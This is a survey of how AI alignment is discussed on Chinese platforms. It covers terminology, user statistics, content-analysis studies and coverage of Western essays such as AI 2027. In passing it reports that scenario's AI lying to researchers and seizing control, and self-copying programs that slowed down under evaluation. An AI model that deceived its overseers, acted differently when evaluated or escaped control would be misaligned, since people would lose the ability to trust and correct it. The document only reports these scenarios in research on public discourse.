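# Chinese-language discussion of AI alignment on Zhihu, Bilibili and WeChat

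## The platforms, the Chinese terms and the kinds of evidence

Much of the public Chinese-language discussion of AI alignment takes place on three platforms: the question-and-answer site Zhihu (知乎), the video site Bilibili (哔哩哔哩) and the public accounts of the messaging app WeChat (微信). A good deal of it responds to English writing, which reaches Chinese readers quickly. In January 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI, and the WeChat account AI Era (新智元) published a Chinese summary the next day (Duff 2026, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*).

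AI alignment (对齐, duìqí) means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese-language survey of the field from Peking University, adds that alignment concerns a system's aims more than its abilities, so a very capable system can be badly aligned. One of its examples comes from experiments with computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. Some programs came to copy themselves more slowly under evaluation than elsewhere, although nobody had programmed them to do so. The evaluation therefore underestimated how fast they normally copied themselves.

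Loss of control (失控, shīkòng) is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The self-copying programs posed no such danger, since their owners could switch them off. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields. It makes the other two problems harder, because people would have to supervise work they could not judge themselves. Ji and colleagues treat getting systems cleverer than people to follow human intentions as an open research problem.

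### How the platforms work

A Zhihu page starts from a single question, and users post their answers below it, some as long as an essay. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) reports that the site puts the answer with the most replies or likes at the top. Visitors therefore see a popular answer first, which helps it stay popular, and people who answer later tend to respond to it as well as to the question. The paper also found that the search engines used in the study recorded the date of the top answer instead of the question's date, so a thread can look newer or older than the discussion in it. Anyone who wants to know whether a thread reacted to a particular essay has to check the answers one by one.

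Zhihu's users include many technology professionals, computer science students and other highly educated people, according to user studies cited by Mao and Shi-Kupfer. Most do not identify themselves, though many state a profession. An answer that begins with "I work on language models" may carry weight with readers who cannot check the claim.

It is hard to say how many people use Zhihu. *知乎2026Q3实现营收6.59亿元* (杨, 2026) reports an average of 14.1 million paying members a month in the third quarter of 2026, and more than a billion accumulated pieces of content, but paying members are only part of the readership. An older figure, 97 million monthly active users in the third quarter of 2022, gives a rough idea of the whole (Zaobao, *知乎三季度录得净亏损2.5亿元人民币*, 2022). Daily users spent more than 41 minutes a day on the site in the last quarter of 2025, according to Zhihu (2026). The company also claims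 that long posts on AI rose by 300% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that the number of creators from other fields who joined in rose by 172%. It gives no base for either figure, and "AI" here covers everything from chip prices to coding tips, so the figures do not show how much of the growth concerns alignment.

On Bilibili, individual uploaders (UP主) publish videos, many of them long enough for a lecture or a detailed explanation. In IT之家's *陈睿谈短内容冲击* (2026), a news report on the company's results, chairman Chen Rui says that short content mainly tries to hold people's attention, while Bilibili's viewers should come away feeling that they have gained something. He was promoting the company to investors, but longer videos do give uploaders room to explain what a misaligned goal is before arguing about whether to worry.

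Bilibili viewers can post ordinary comments below a video or "bullet comments" (弹幕, dànmù) that fly across the picture. Later viewers see each bullet comment at the point in the video where it was posted, so someone watching alone seems to be part of an audience. Bullet comments have room for a joke, a groan or a correction, but hardly any for an argument. A comment such as "here it comes" means nothing without its place in the video, so a researcher who collects only the text loses most of the evidence.

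Bilibili had 394 million monthly and nearly 124 million daily active users in the third quarter of 2026, according to company figures reported in *Bilibili net profit up 8pc in Q3, active users hit record high* (Feng, 2026). Users spent an average of 121 minutes a day on the platform.

WeChat is mainly a messaging app, but its public accounts (公众号, gōngzhònghào) let people and organisations send articles to subscribers. An article may be a few paragraphs or, as Mao and Shi-Kupfer note, as long as an academic paper. Subscribers can forward it to a friend, a group chat or the feed that their contacts see. Outsiders can read the article and some public reactions, but they can't see any discussion of it in closed groups, such as a two-hundred-person chat among colleagues.

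Tencent's results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), reports 1,449 million monthly active accounts at the end of September 2026 for WeChat and Weixin, its mainland Chinese version, combined. This figure covers the whole app, including people who use it only for payments. It can't be compared with Bilibili's viewers and Zhihu's paying members to rank the three platforms as places to discuss AI.

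Discussions also cross from one platform to another. Mao and Shi-Kupfer open with a case from 2020 in which a journalism student at Tsinghua University interviewed two young researchers from the AI company Megvii about ethics and posted the video on Bilibili. A widely reposted WeChat article then cited the video as proof that young people were ready to help write the rules for AI. A researcher who looked only at WeChat would find the article but not the interview itself.

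### The Chinese terms

The word 安全 (ānquán) causes the most trouble because it covers both safety and security. 食品安全 is food safety, 国家安全 is national security and 网络安全 is cybersecurity. English writers on AI usually use "safety" for accidents and systems that go wrong by themselves, and "security" for attackers, theft and threats to the state. In Chinese, both "AI safety" and "AI security" ordinarily become 人工智能安全. Ji and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by printing "AI Safety" as the English keyword next to the Chinese one. A headline has no such gloss, so a reader who sees 人工智能安全 may think of leaked data, foreign hackers or a machine that will not switch off.

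The boundary is not perfectly clean in English either. Ji and colleagues remark that the line between alignment and AI safety is becoming blurred, and their section on AI safety beyond alignment covers criminals who use faked video for fraud, terrorists who might seek help with biological weapons, and companies that cut corners because a rival is ahead. But an English writer can choose the narrower word, while a Chinese writer has to add words to narrow the meaning.

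对齐 is a narrower term, which in everyday Chinese means to line things up, such as text along a margin. The technical sense is borrowed from English, as the citations in Ji and colleagues show. For their definition, they cite a 2018 English-language paper by Jan Leike and colleagues. This shows where the concept came from, but not when the word became common among Chinese readers. Someone who has never met the technical sense would learn little about it from the word 对齐, and would hardly find the word alarming.

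价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí), "value alignment", has a narrower meaning in the survey than 对齐 alone. Ji and colleagues distinguish between getting a system to carry out a task as its user intended, which need not involve morals, and getting it to respect ethical norms. They use 价值对齐 for the ethical part, citing a 2021 work by Gabriel and Ghazavi. The term raises the question of whose values are meant, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that people from different cultures may disagree widely. On social media, a writer may use 价值对齐 for the whole field. A reader might also take it to mean that chatbots must keep to officially approved values, since Chinese content rules also refer to values.

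失控 joins the characters for "lose" and "control". Chinese speakers use it for a skidding car, a fire or somebody's temper. Duff quotes a Zhihu user who felt that "we are now seconds before this car goes out of control", with the passengers in the back still discussing dinner. The word implies that people once had control, but not that the machine wanted anything. It also covers failures of any severity. A chatbot that insults a customer and a system that no government can shut down can both be 失控, so a search for the word will return both.

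Ji and colleagues also use 可控性 (kěkòngxìng), "controllability", for the opposite condition, in which people can supervise a system and correct its mistakes, and it does not resist being shut down or having its goals changed.

A translator who picks one of these words decides the meaning for the reader. For example, the invented English sentence "Companies should solve the safety problem before they build superintelligence" could acceptably be translated into Chinese in any of the following ways.

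| Chinese version | Back into English | What a reader may take from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 企业应先解决安全问题，再研发超级智能。 | Companies should first solve the safety/security problem, then develop superintelligence. | The danger could be an accident, a cyberattack, a data leak or a threat to the state. |
| 企业应先解决对齐问题，再研发超级智能。 | Companies should first solve the alignment problem, then develop superintelligence. | The danger lies in what the system aims at. Hackers have dropped out of the sentence. |
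| 企业应先确保系统可控，再研发超级智能。 | Companies should first make sure the system is controllable, then develop superintelligence. | Somebody must be able to stop the system. Who that should be, and what the system values, stay open. |

The first version is the most literal and the vaguest. None of them is a mistranslation, so a difference in emphasis between an English essay and its Chinese version is weak evidence that anyone meant to change it. Other substitutions are stronger evidence of a deliberate change. Duff found that a Chinese translation of Amodei's essay, published by a headhunting firm, rendered "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, as "large state entities". Chinese has an ordinary name for the Party, so a gap in vocabulary cannot explain the substitution.

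Some of the terms are not yet standardized. Within a few pages, Ji and colleagues use both 超级对齐 and 超对齐 for "superalignment", the alignment of systems smarter than people. They call such systems both 超智能 and 超级人工智能, and 超级智能 is also in use. Keyword searches can therefore miss relevant posts. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", so they could have missed an article that used only 对齐 or 失控.

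### Who runs the accounts

Much of the foreign writing that reaches Chinese readers comes through technology media. Duff singles out AI Era and Synced (机器之心), two AI-focused WeChat accounts with millions of followers each. Mainstream sites regularly republish their articles, so a summary by one AI Era editor may reach people who have never read the account.

Companies publish through research institutes as well as press offices. The best known is the Tencent Research Institute, the social research arm of the company that owns WeChat. Mao and Shi-Kupfer say it publishes prolifically on AI ethics, with a particular focus on explaining European principles and regulations to Chinese readers. The institute has expertise, but it also has a commercial stake in which rules are adopted.

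Academics also write for public accounts or let media accounts publish their texts. Mao and Shi-Kupfer name, among others, the philosopher Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zeng Yi, who directed a centre on AI ethics and safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The account that publishes an article may therefore not belong to its author. Mao and Shi-Kupfer classified a scholar's text in a media account as academic, but the same text would count as journalism if articles were sorted by account.

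Individual users include engineers, students and novelists. The Chinese term self-media (自媒体, zìméitǐ) covers accounts that publish commentary without being licensed news organisations, whether they are run by one hobbyist or a business with staff. Individuals are far more prominent on Zhihu than on WeChat, where scholars, media and companies wrote most of the articles on AI ethics that Mao and Shi-Kupfer sampled.

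### What the evidence can show

Content analysis, in which researchers sort many texts into defined categories and count them, is the best guide to which themes are common, but its results depend on which texts the search finds. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found WeChat articles through the search engine Sogou, because WeChat gives outsiders little direct access to its data, and they say they cannot tell how Sogou's algorithm shaped their sample. They also excluded posts that consisted only of audio, video or images, and did not study Bilibili.

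A coverage study examines how Chinese writers treated a known text. Duff collected 61 Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI, which let him compare each summary with its original and see what was missing. But such a collection includes only sources that discuss one of the essays, so it cannot show what share of Chinese writing on AI is concerned with superintelligence.

Close reading of a thread or video shows details that are lost in counts, such as the reasons people give, their jokes and the point at which somebody changes the subject. It provides little evidence of how many others think the same. Surveys can reach people who never post anything, but a question about 安全 is as ambiguous as the word itself. Published rules and enforcement records show what the authorities forbid and whom they have punished, but not why a particular editor cut a particular paragraph. The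 people involved are often the only source for that and for how translators choose their texts, though they have some interest in believing that their work matters.

View counts need more care than the other evidence, although they look more solid. Most of Duff's sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more than 100,000. The top band has no upper limit, so it would include both an article with 110,000 views and one with two million. Any platform that caps its public view counter hides the same kind of difference. Duff estimates that two of the essays probably had more than a million Chinese readers each, but adding up views across articles counts a person who opened five summaries of the same essay five times. Totals can also be too low, because the count on an original article misses people who read it on another site. Duff found Zhihu threads with nearly 200,000 and nearly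 280,000 views, but these counts show only that people opened the page, and some will have read the top answer and left. A high count is reasonable evidence that a topic reached people beyond specialists, but it is no evidence that readers agreed with the article or finished it.

Deleted posts are missing from every sample. Authors may have deleted their own posts, or the platform may have removed them, with or without an instruction from the authorities. Researchers who search later usually find no sign that these posts existed. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's WeChat material goes back to 2014, so some articles could have been deleted during the six years before the search. The losses are unlikely to be random, because a post that blamed the government for an AI danger was more likely to be removed than one that explained a training method. If hardly any surviving posts connect loss of control with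 the Chinese state, this may be because few people wrote such posts or because most were deleted, and researchers could tell which only from copies saved at the time of posting.

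## Content analysis of WeChat and Zhihu posts on AI ethics, 2014 to 2020

Mao and Shi-Kupfer analysed posts from November 2014 to December 2020. ChatGPT appeared almost two years later, so the posts show how people wrote about AI when the examples they had were self-driving cars, face recognition and chatbots that repeated racist remarks.

Searches for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" returned 1,173 WeChat posts and 1,123 Zhihu threads. Removing duplicates, promotions for books and events, and purely factual news left 395 WeChat articles. On Zhihu, the study excluded threads with fewer than three answers, one-sentence questions, and answers that were very short or irrelevant. This left 124 questions with three answers each, or 372 posts. For each text, the study recorded the type of author, any foreign sources, whether the writer saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, and up to three reasons and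 three recommendations.

### Who wrote, and what they cited

Researchers wrote 47.1% of the WeChat articles, media accounts 18.2%, the technology industry 18%, and government-affiliated organisations and party-state media 6.1%. The general public wrote only 6.3%. On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65.3% of the posts, people who said they worked in industry 16.1%, and academics 14%. Mao and Shi-Kupfer counted anonymous users and users without an informative profile as general public, so engineers or academics may have written some of those posts.

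The WeChat authors knew the foreign literature well. Of these authors, 30.1% cited American sources, 8.4% cited European ones and 28.9% cited both. The principles they cited most often were Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. They also often cited the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom's argument was therefore circulating on WeChat before the newer Western essays whose Chinese coverage Duff studied.

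Zhihu users seldom cited foreign scholarship. They mentioned films such as *The Matrix* and *Upgrade* and the television series *Black Mirror*, mostly when they wrote about AI as a threat to humanity. English-language debate also reached them through remarks by famous people. One thread in the sample asked what to make of Stephen Hawking's claim that AI might threaten human survival, and another asked users to choose between the views of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

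### Risks, hopes and a mixed category

On WeChat, 27.1% of the articles stressed the risks of AI and 7.1% its benefits. On Zhihu, 38.7% of the posts stressed risks and 19.4% benefits. However, 28.1% of the WeChat articles made no assessment, compared with 6.5% of the Zhihu posts. Many of the texts without an assessment were academic papers that went straight into a philosophical problem. Among texts that did make an assessment, similar shares stressed risks, about 38% on WeChat and 41% on Zhihu, but the share stressing benefits was still higher on Zhihu, at roughly 21% compared with 10% on WeChat.

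The rest, 37.7% on WeChat and 35.5% on Zhihu, were "neutral", which usually meant the writer saw both good and bad in AI. WeChat authors often called AI a double-edged sword whose effects depend on its users. On Zhihu, people who knew the technology often distinguished today's narrow systems from "strong" or "super" AI, and argued that humans could still decide how AI develops.

The platforms differed more in what people worried about. These are the shares that Mao and Shi-Kupfer report for each kind of concern:

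| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility, including legal liability | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| "Concerns for humanity" | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Employment | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Systems whose workings people cannot understand | 5.6% | 2.3% |

"Concerns for humanity" is the category nearest to loss of control, but it covers two different worries. Some writers imagined AI surpassing people and threatening the human race, a scenario especially common on Zhihu before 2018. Others feared that AI would isolate people from one another, or that hospitals and schools would lose the human touch. The 10.3% figure includes both groups, so it is not the share of concerns about extinction.

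It isn't an upper limit either. Mao and Shi-Kupfer placed Zhihu posts about a self-conscious AI that manipulates people under "human autonomy", along with WeChat articles about doctors who lose their skills because they rely on software. Counting fears of loss of control would require recoding the posts in both categories.

The Zhihu figure of 9.1% is doubtful. Mao and Shi-Kupfer call employment, at 11.7%, the second most frequent concern on Zhihu, but none of the other seven shares is higher. They also write that Zhihu users emphasize the future of humanity more than WeChat authors do, but the printed percentage is slightly higher for WeChat. The eight Zhihu shares add up to 53.6%, against 90.7% for WeChat. There may be a misprint or a difference in how they calculated the shares, so the 9.1% is weak evidence until somebody checks the data.

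### Marxism, silicon and the question of control

Marxist theory came up often on Zhihu. In a 2019 thread about what use capitalists would have for ordinary low-skilled workers, one user assumed that AI would eliminate human labour. The user argued that workers without wages cannot buy anything, so capitalists, who need customers, will hold AI at a level "not too high or too low". Without capitalists, the user wrote, everyone would own the means of production, the machines would make enough for all, and people would work because they wanted to. An elected body could manage this economy, or AI could run it directly.

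One weak point is the assumption that capitalists can hold back together, since a firm that limited its own AI might lose to a rival that did not. A more important problem for alignment is that the argument depends entirely on who owns AI and assumes that the machines will do what their owners want. The user treats AI management as a convenience and does not address whether people could later take the job back, which would matter to a reader worried about loss of control. Another Zhihu user worried that a few powerful actors would use AI to exploit the majority. This danger comes from the people who control AI, and aligning AI more closely with its owners' wishes would make it worse.

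The "carbon to silicon" argument comes from a 2014 thread about whether users were afraid of AI. One user was not, because "what should come is always coming". The user argued that the human body is too fragile for journeys measured in light years or a history measured in hundreds of thousands of years, so civilisation will probably have to move from a carbon basis to a silicon one. It is unclear whether this means that people would live on in machines or that machines would succeed them. If the user meant the second, they were calmly accepting what others would call extinction. Mao and Shi-Kupfer discuss the post under neutral perceptions of AI, which fits its tone but means that "neutral" can include someone who may expect humans to disappear.

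Recommendations appeared in 63.5% of the WeChat articles and 14.2% of the Zhihu posts. WeChat authors most often called for laws, regulations and standards (31.2% of recommendations). On Zhihu, the most common recommendation (28.3%) was that individuals or humankind should adapt, for instance by learning some programming. One user supported this with Sun Tzu's maxim about knowing yourself and your enemy.

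The recommendation closest to alignment was to build ethical standards into a system's design. It made up 17% of the recommendations on Zhihu and 11% on WeChat. In a 2015 thread about why AI should be kind, one user wanted designers to follow the ethical priorities of a particular society. These percentages are based on very small numbers. About 53 Zhihu posts contained recommendations, and the published shares fit whole numbers out of 53, so 17% would be nine recommendations in six years.

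### How far the method supports the numbers

Mao and Shi-Kupfer first searched for Zhihu threads through the search engine Baidu and found 760. After Sogou, another search engine, began to support searches of Zhihu, they found 363 more, nearly a third of the final pool. A further search engine might have added many more. They searched WeChat from a newly registered account and Zhihu without logging in, to avoid personalised results.

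The search terms probably also shaped the contrast between authors. "AI ethics" is the name of an academic field, and scholars put it in their titles, while a hobbyist who thinks that robots will take over may never use the word "ethics". The high share of researchers on WeChat therefore applies to articles on AI ethics and is weak evidence of who wrote on AI in general.

Taking three answers per question gives a thread with hundreds of answers the same weight as a thread with three. It also makes the sample less varied than 372 independent posts would be, because answers in the same thread influence each other. The researchers excluded threads with fewer than three answers, so the sample omits questions that attracted little interest.

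Both authors coded only 20 random items from each platform as a check. They compared their results and agreed on how to proceed, but did not publish a measure of how often their codes had matched before that discussion. One author then seems to have coded WeChat and the other Zhihu. If so, part of the difference between the platforms could come from differences in how the two authors coded. This matters little for the type of author, which is often visible on the page, but more for judgements such as "neutral".

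Deleted posts may have affected the results on bias in particular. Most of the WeChat examples of biased AI came from abroad, such as Amazon's recruitment software, which favoured men. The only Chinese cases of discriminatory use involved companies charging customers different prices. Authors may also have been cautious about the Chinese state or, more simply, may have borrowed their cases from the English literature they were reading.

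In her summary of the study, Mao argues that the anxiety in these posts contradicts the common view that Chinese people are more positive about digital technology. The evidence is too weak to support her claim, because people who write about AI ethics are likely to have some worry about AI. Their posts can be anxious even if most of the population is hopeful, as the national polls cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* suggest it is.

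### A larger study that found little criticism

Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020) give a very different picture of WeChat in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*. They compared AI articles there with official coverage on People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, using 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018. They found the two similar, although they had expected WeChat to challenge official views. Industry and political actors dominated both, most articles dealt with AI's economic potential, evaluations were strongly positive, and there was little critical debate.

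Both studies can be right, because they sampled different material. Zeng and colleagues included AI articles of every kind, such as product launches and investment news, while Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for ethics and then excluded factual news. A few hundred critical or reflective articles could easily exist among a mass of enthusiastic ones without changing the average tone. Zeng and colleagues also judged tone partly by comparing the numbers of positive and negative words, which can miss an argument made in neutral language. Their larger study is still the better guide to how much attention Chinese readers gave to the dangers of AI, and it suggests they gave little.

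Chinese news outlets did report critically on AI and algorithms. *Scrutinizing Algorithms* (2024) examines 23 investigations they published between 2019 and 2023.

### What changed after ChatGPT

Later researchers have mostly studied reactions to ChatGPT and other generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. Many now use topic modelling, in which a program groups words that tend to occur together, such as "teacher", "homework" and "exam", and the researchers name each group. This lets them analyse far more text than two people could read, but the categories are coarser.

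*What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2024) uses a topic model and human coding to compare 40,618 comments posted on Chinese social platforms before the release of ChatGPT with 73,775 posted afterwards. Enthusiasm and fear both grew, and competition between countries drew more attention. The comments remained contradictory and "abstract and grandiose", with few practical proposals. Similarly, in the older Zhihu sample, 65.3% of the answers discussed AI at a general, philosophical level and few made recommendations.

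*Risk Characteristics and Semantic Imagery of Generative AI* (Kuang and Liu, 2024) is the closest successor study on Zhihu. Kuang and Liu found two main themes, the short-term risks of ChatGPT for the spread of information and the long-term risks of AI for human society. Users mainly identified risks to national security and to their own finances. They saw AI as a low-harm risk that people take on voluntarily, but they felt uncertain about it. Their responses included teaching themselves about the technology, which was already the favourite advice on Zhihu before 2021. The concern about national security is newer, since Mao and Shi-Kupfer had found almost no interest in military AI among Zhihu users.

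"Long-term risks for human society" could include either loss of control or mass unemployment, so it is ambiguous, like the older "concerns for humanity". A low average for expected harm can also hide a minority who expect catastrophe. Liao and Lee's *Public Perceptions of Generative AI* compared Zhihu with the English-language sites Quora and Reddit. It found polarised feelings on Zhihu, where the main subjects were content creation, ethics and personalised learning.

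Mao and Shi-Kupfer left out Bilibili, but others have since studied it. *Analysis of ChatGPT Users' Online Comments Based on Topic Emotion* sorts 3,568 comments into four topics: uses, technical ability, the effects of the technology and the quality of its output. It identifies competition for jobs, unreliable answers and dependence on the tool as problems. *Analyzing Public Sentiment Towards AI*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, found more negative comments on Bilibili than on YouTube and traced them mainly to students. But *Intelligent education*, which uses more than 40,000 comments from Bilibili, the microblogging site Weibo and the short-video app Douyin, reports fairly positive attitudes to AI in education. *How the public views AI in vocational education in China* (Sun, Chen and Zhang, 2026) analyses Bilibili comments on that subject alone.

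Results from Weibo also depend heavily on what researchers search for. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (Tian, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that attitudes became more positive as the technology improved. *AI冲击何以引发职业焦虑?* ("Why does the impact of AI cause job anxiety?") found mostly negative feelings in posts from late 2022 to the end of 2024, but those posts were about unemployment. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) studied 20,037 posts on AI ethics and found that institutions stressed compliance with the rules while ordinary users often turned to satire. Sentiment software may misread satire by scoring a sarcastic compliment as praise.

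These studies do not report alignment or loss of control among their main themes. *A Comparative Study on the Response Characteristics of ChatGPT and Zhihu*, which compares ChatGPT's answers with popular human ones, does list "civilisation out of control" (文明失控) among the dangers to guard against, but the warning is the researchers' own, and they did not count how many Zhihu users shared it. Topic models are also poorly suited to finding rare subjects. If two hundred comments out of 70,000 discussed misaligned goals, the model would probably group them under a larger topic such as "the future of humanity", and the published results would not show them.

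## Two studies of how Chinese media covered Western essays on superintelligence

Coverage studies suit a rare subject such as superintelligence better than topic models do, and two of them examine how Chinese media covered Western essays about it. In April 2025, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined the first Chinese reactions to a single essay. jeanne_ and eeeee, who publish under those usernames, posted the study on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two English-language sites where people often discuss AI risk. Duff studied coverage of the same essay and three others, and published his results in May 2026. He is a British diplomat on sabbatical who trained in written Chinese for a posting to Hong Kong, and he did the work as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

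### The four essays

*Situational Awareness* is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund. He wants the United States to stay dominant in AI through a national effort like the Manhattan Project.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, came out in March 2025. It mainly argues that states may deter one another from developing superintelligence.

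*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a race to superintelligence between two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and a small American committee ends up in control.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the main dangers of what he calls "powerful AI" and possible defences against them. He counts the Chinese Communist Party among those dangers and sees a clear path from its rule to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

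All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years, and Duff considers competition between the United States and China a central theme of each.

### Duff's 61 sources

Duff collected sources from mainland China only. He gives these figures:

| Essay | Chinese sources | Estimated readership | Sources that mention US-China competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
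| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| *AI 2027* | More than 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | More than 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| All four | 61 | Not given | 43% |

Duff thinks the increase over time shows that advanced AI is becoming more prominent in China, perhaps partly because of the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in early 2025. The dates only partly support this, because *Superintelligence Strategy* came out after DeepSeek's breakthrough, one month before *AI 2027*, and received the least coverage of all. Duff attributes the low coverage to its subject, nuclear-style deterrence between the two countries, which he considers both sensitive and dull for readers who want to know what AI will do. Some of the interest in *Situational Awareness* also had little to do with when it was published. A second wave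 of articles came about a year later, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was reporting high returns, so some of the 13 sources may have been more interested in his investing than in his argument.

State-affiliated organisations published little on the essays. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site, covered *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Commercial outlets published far more, with Sina Finance, the investors' site Xueqiu, the 21st Century Business Herald and the Chinese company Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) all covering the four essays extensively. Many readers therefore came across the idea of superintelligence on a site they visit for business news.

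Overall, 43% of the sources (26 of 61) mentioned the competition, but the share varied widely between essays. If each source dealt with one essay, the two published shares imply that about 12 of those 26 sources covered *AI 2027* and four covered *The Adolescence of Technology*. The remaining ten or so come from the 19 sources on the other two essays. More than half of the sources on the three older essays therefore mentioned the competition, and the low total is mostly due to the coverage of *The Adolescence of Technology*.

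The structure of the essays may explain some of this. The race between the two countries is central to the plot of *AI 2027*, whereas Amodei's essay discusses several dangers, and a writer can omit one and still make sense of the rest. Editors may also have become more careful between April 2025 and January 2026. Four sources are too few to show which explanation is right.

Duff counted a source towards the 43% if it mentioned the competition at all, and he found that almost all of these sources mentioned it only in passing. The share that discussed it at any length must be much smaller. In his article, Duff does not say how he searched for the sources or whether a second person checked his coding. A second check matters little for judging whether an article mentions China, but more for judging whether its framing is neutral.

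### The first days of *AI 2027*

For the earlier study, jeanne_ and eeeee searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and also used Deep Research, an AI search tool. They focused on 4 to 7 April 2025, the first days after the essay's release, and collected nine items. The table gives their findings on each.

| Item | What became of the material on China | Recorded reach |
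| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Era article, on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | Absent from the timeline | Unknown |
| Zhihu thread | Users discussed it openly, and many complained of bias against China | 155,480 views |
| Bilibili walk-through of the essay | Mostly kept | 105 views |
| Bilibili excerpt from an interview with two of the essay's authors | The uploader left out the part on the race with China | 844 views |
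| Weibo post by an account with links to Peking University | One brief mention of the race | Not given |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | Kept, including the theft of an American model | Not given |
| Post on Juejin, a site for programmers | Kept, including Taiwan, under the label "science fiction" | 24 views by 18 April |
| Column by Liu Pangpang on Tencent News | Rivalry removed, but one line about China kept | One like, one comment |
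| Post on the blog Yumiok | Absent | Not given |

By these descriptions, five of the nine items mention the rivalry between the two countries: the Zhihu thread, the first Bilibili video, the Weibo post, Liu Wei's blog and the Juejin post. That is 56%, close to the 60% Duff found for the same essay a year later. Nine items are a tiny sample, and Duff's collection probably includes some of them, but the coverage left out the rivalry about as often in both studies.

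In the earlier study, jeanne_ and eeeee add that less regulated places, such as personal blogs and niche video channels, covered China more. AI Era's WeChat article left the Chinese part of the story out of its timeline, and two large news sites carried the same text. The Juejin post, which jeanne_ and eeeee consider the most faithful of the nine sources, had 24 views after two weeks. But users discussed China openly in the Zhihu thread, which had by far the most recorded views of the nine. A percentage that gives each source equal weight therefore cannot show how many readers learned that *AI 2027* is about a race with China.

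### AI Era's timeline beside the original

AI Era published its article less than a day after the essay came out. The headline announced a "doomsday timeline" in which superintelligence takes over the world in 2027 and humans become NPCs, the computer-controlled background characters in video games. Near the top, the article summarised the scenario as a list of dates. Here are the entries up to March 2027 in the original and in AI Era's list, which jeanne_ and eeeee translated in full:

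| Date | *AI 2027* | AI Era |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | Unreliable AI assistants reach the market | No entry |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds enormous data centres to beat China and its American competitors | The world's most expensive AI is born |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain automates coding and speeds up its research | Programming becomes automated |
| Mid-2026 | "China Wakes Up": the Party leadership begins to nationalise AI research, and its spies plan to steal an American model | No entry |
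| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs | AI replaces some jobs |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain trains Agent-2, a system that never stops learning | No entry |
| February 2027 | "China Steals Agent-2" | No entry |
| March 2027 | Breakthroughs lead to Agent-3 | A breakthrough leads to Agent-2 |

AI Era's list continues with self-improving AI in June, artificial general intelligence in July and an AI better than human researchers in September. In December, a system called Agent-5 is consolidating its power, and humans have only a few months left to control their future.

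Two of the four missing entries, mid-2025 and January 2027, are mainly about the technology and look like they were cut for length. But length alone is a poor explanation for other choices. AI Era kept the loss of some jobs in late 2026, which has little effect on the plot, and left out a theft that changes the story's course. Its entry for late 2025 also keeps the expensive AI and drops the countries and companies competing to build it.

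The mistake about Agent-2 probably has a simpler cause. The original entry for March opens with thousands of copies of Agent-2 at work and only later names the new system, Agent-3. Someone writing in a hurry could easily have mistaken Agent-2 for the new system. The mistake makes the timeline impossible, because Agent-2 is stolen in February, a month before it is supposedly created. Nothing suggests that AI Era intended this.

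Leaving out China also removes much of the essay's argument about safety. In the essay's *Summary*, the theft leaves China only a few months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them, and the company must decide whether to return to a weaker model. Because China is so close behind, OpenBrain is under pressure to continue despite the warning signs. Readers of AI Era's timeline learn that AI will escape human control, but not why people who saw this coming might continue anyway. The timeline also omits the second ending, in which OpenBrain slows down and the United States makes a deal with China's own misaligned superintelligence.

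Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote two endings because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. AI Era's list leads to only one of them. But the article closes by quoting critics who consider the scenario unscientific or unrealistic, and by calling some of the authors' views extreme.

#### The 76 pages

AI Era's headline also called *AI 2027* a 76-page report. According to jeanne_ and eeeee, it has 71 pages, and several of the Chinese items gave the wrong number. Two writers who give the same wrong count probably took it from one place rather than each looking it up. Scholars who compare old manuscripts use shared mistakes in the same way to work out who copied from whom.

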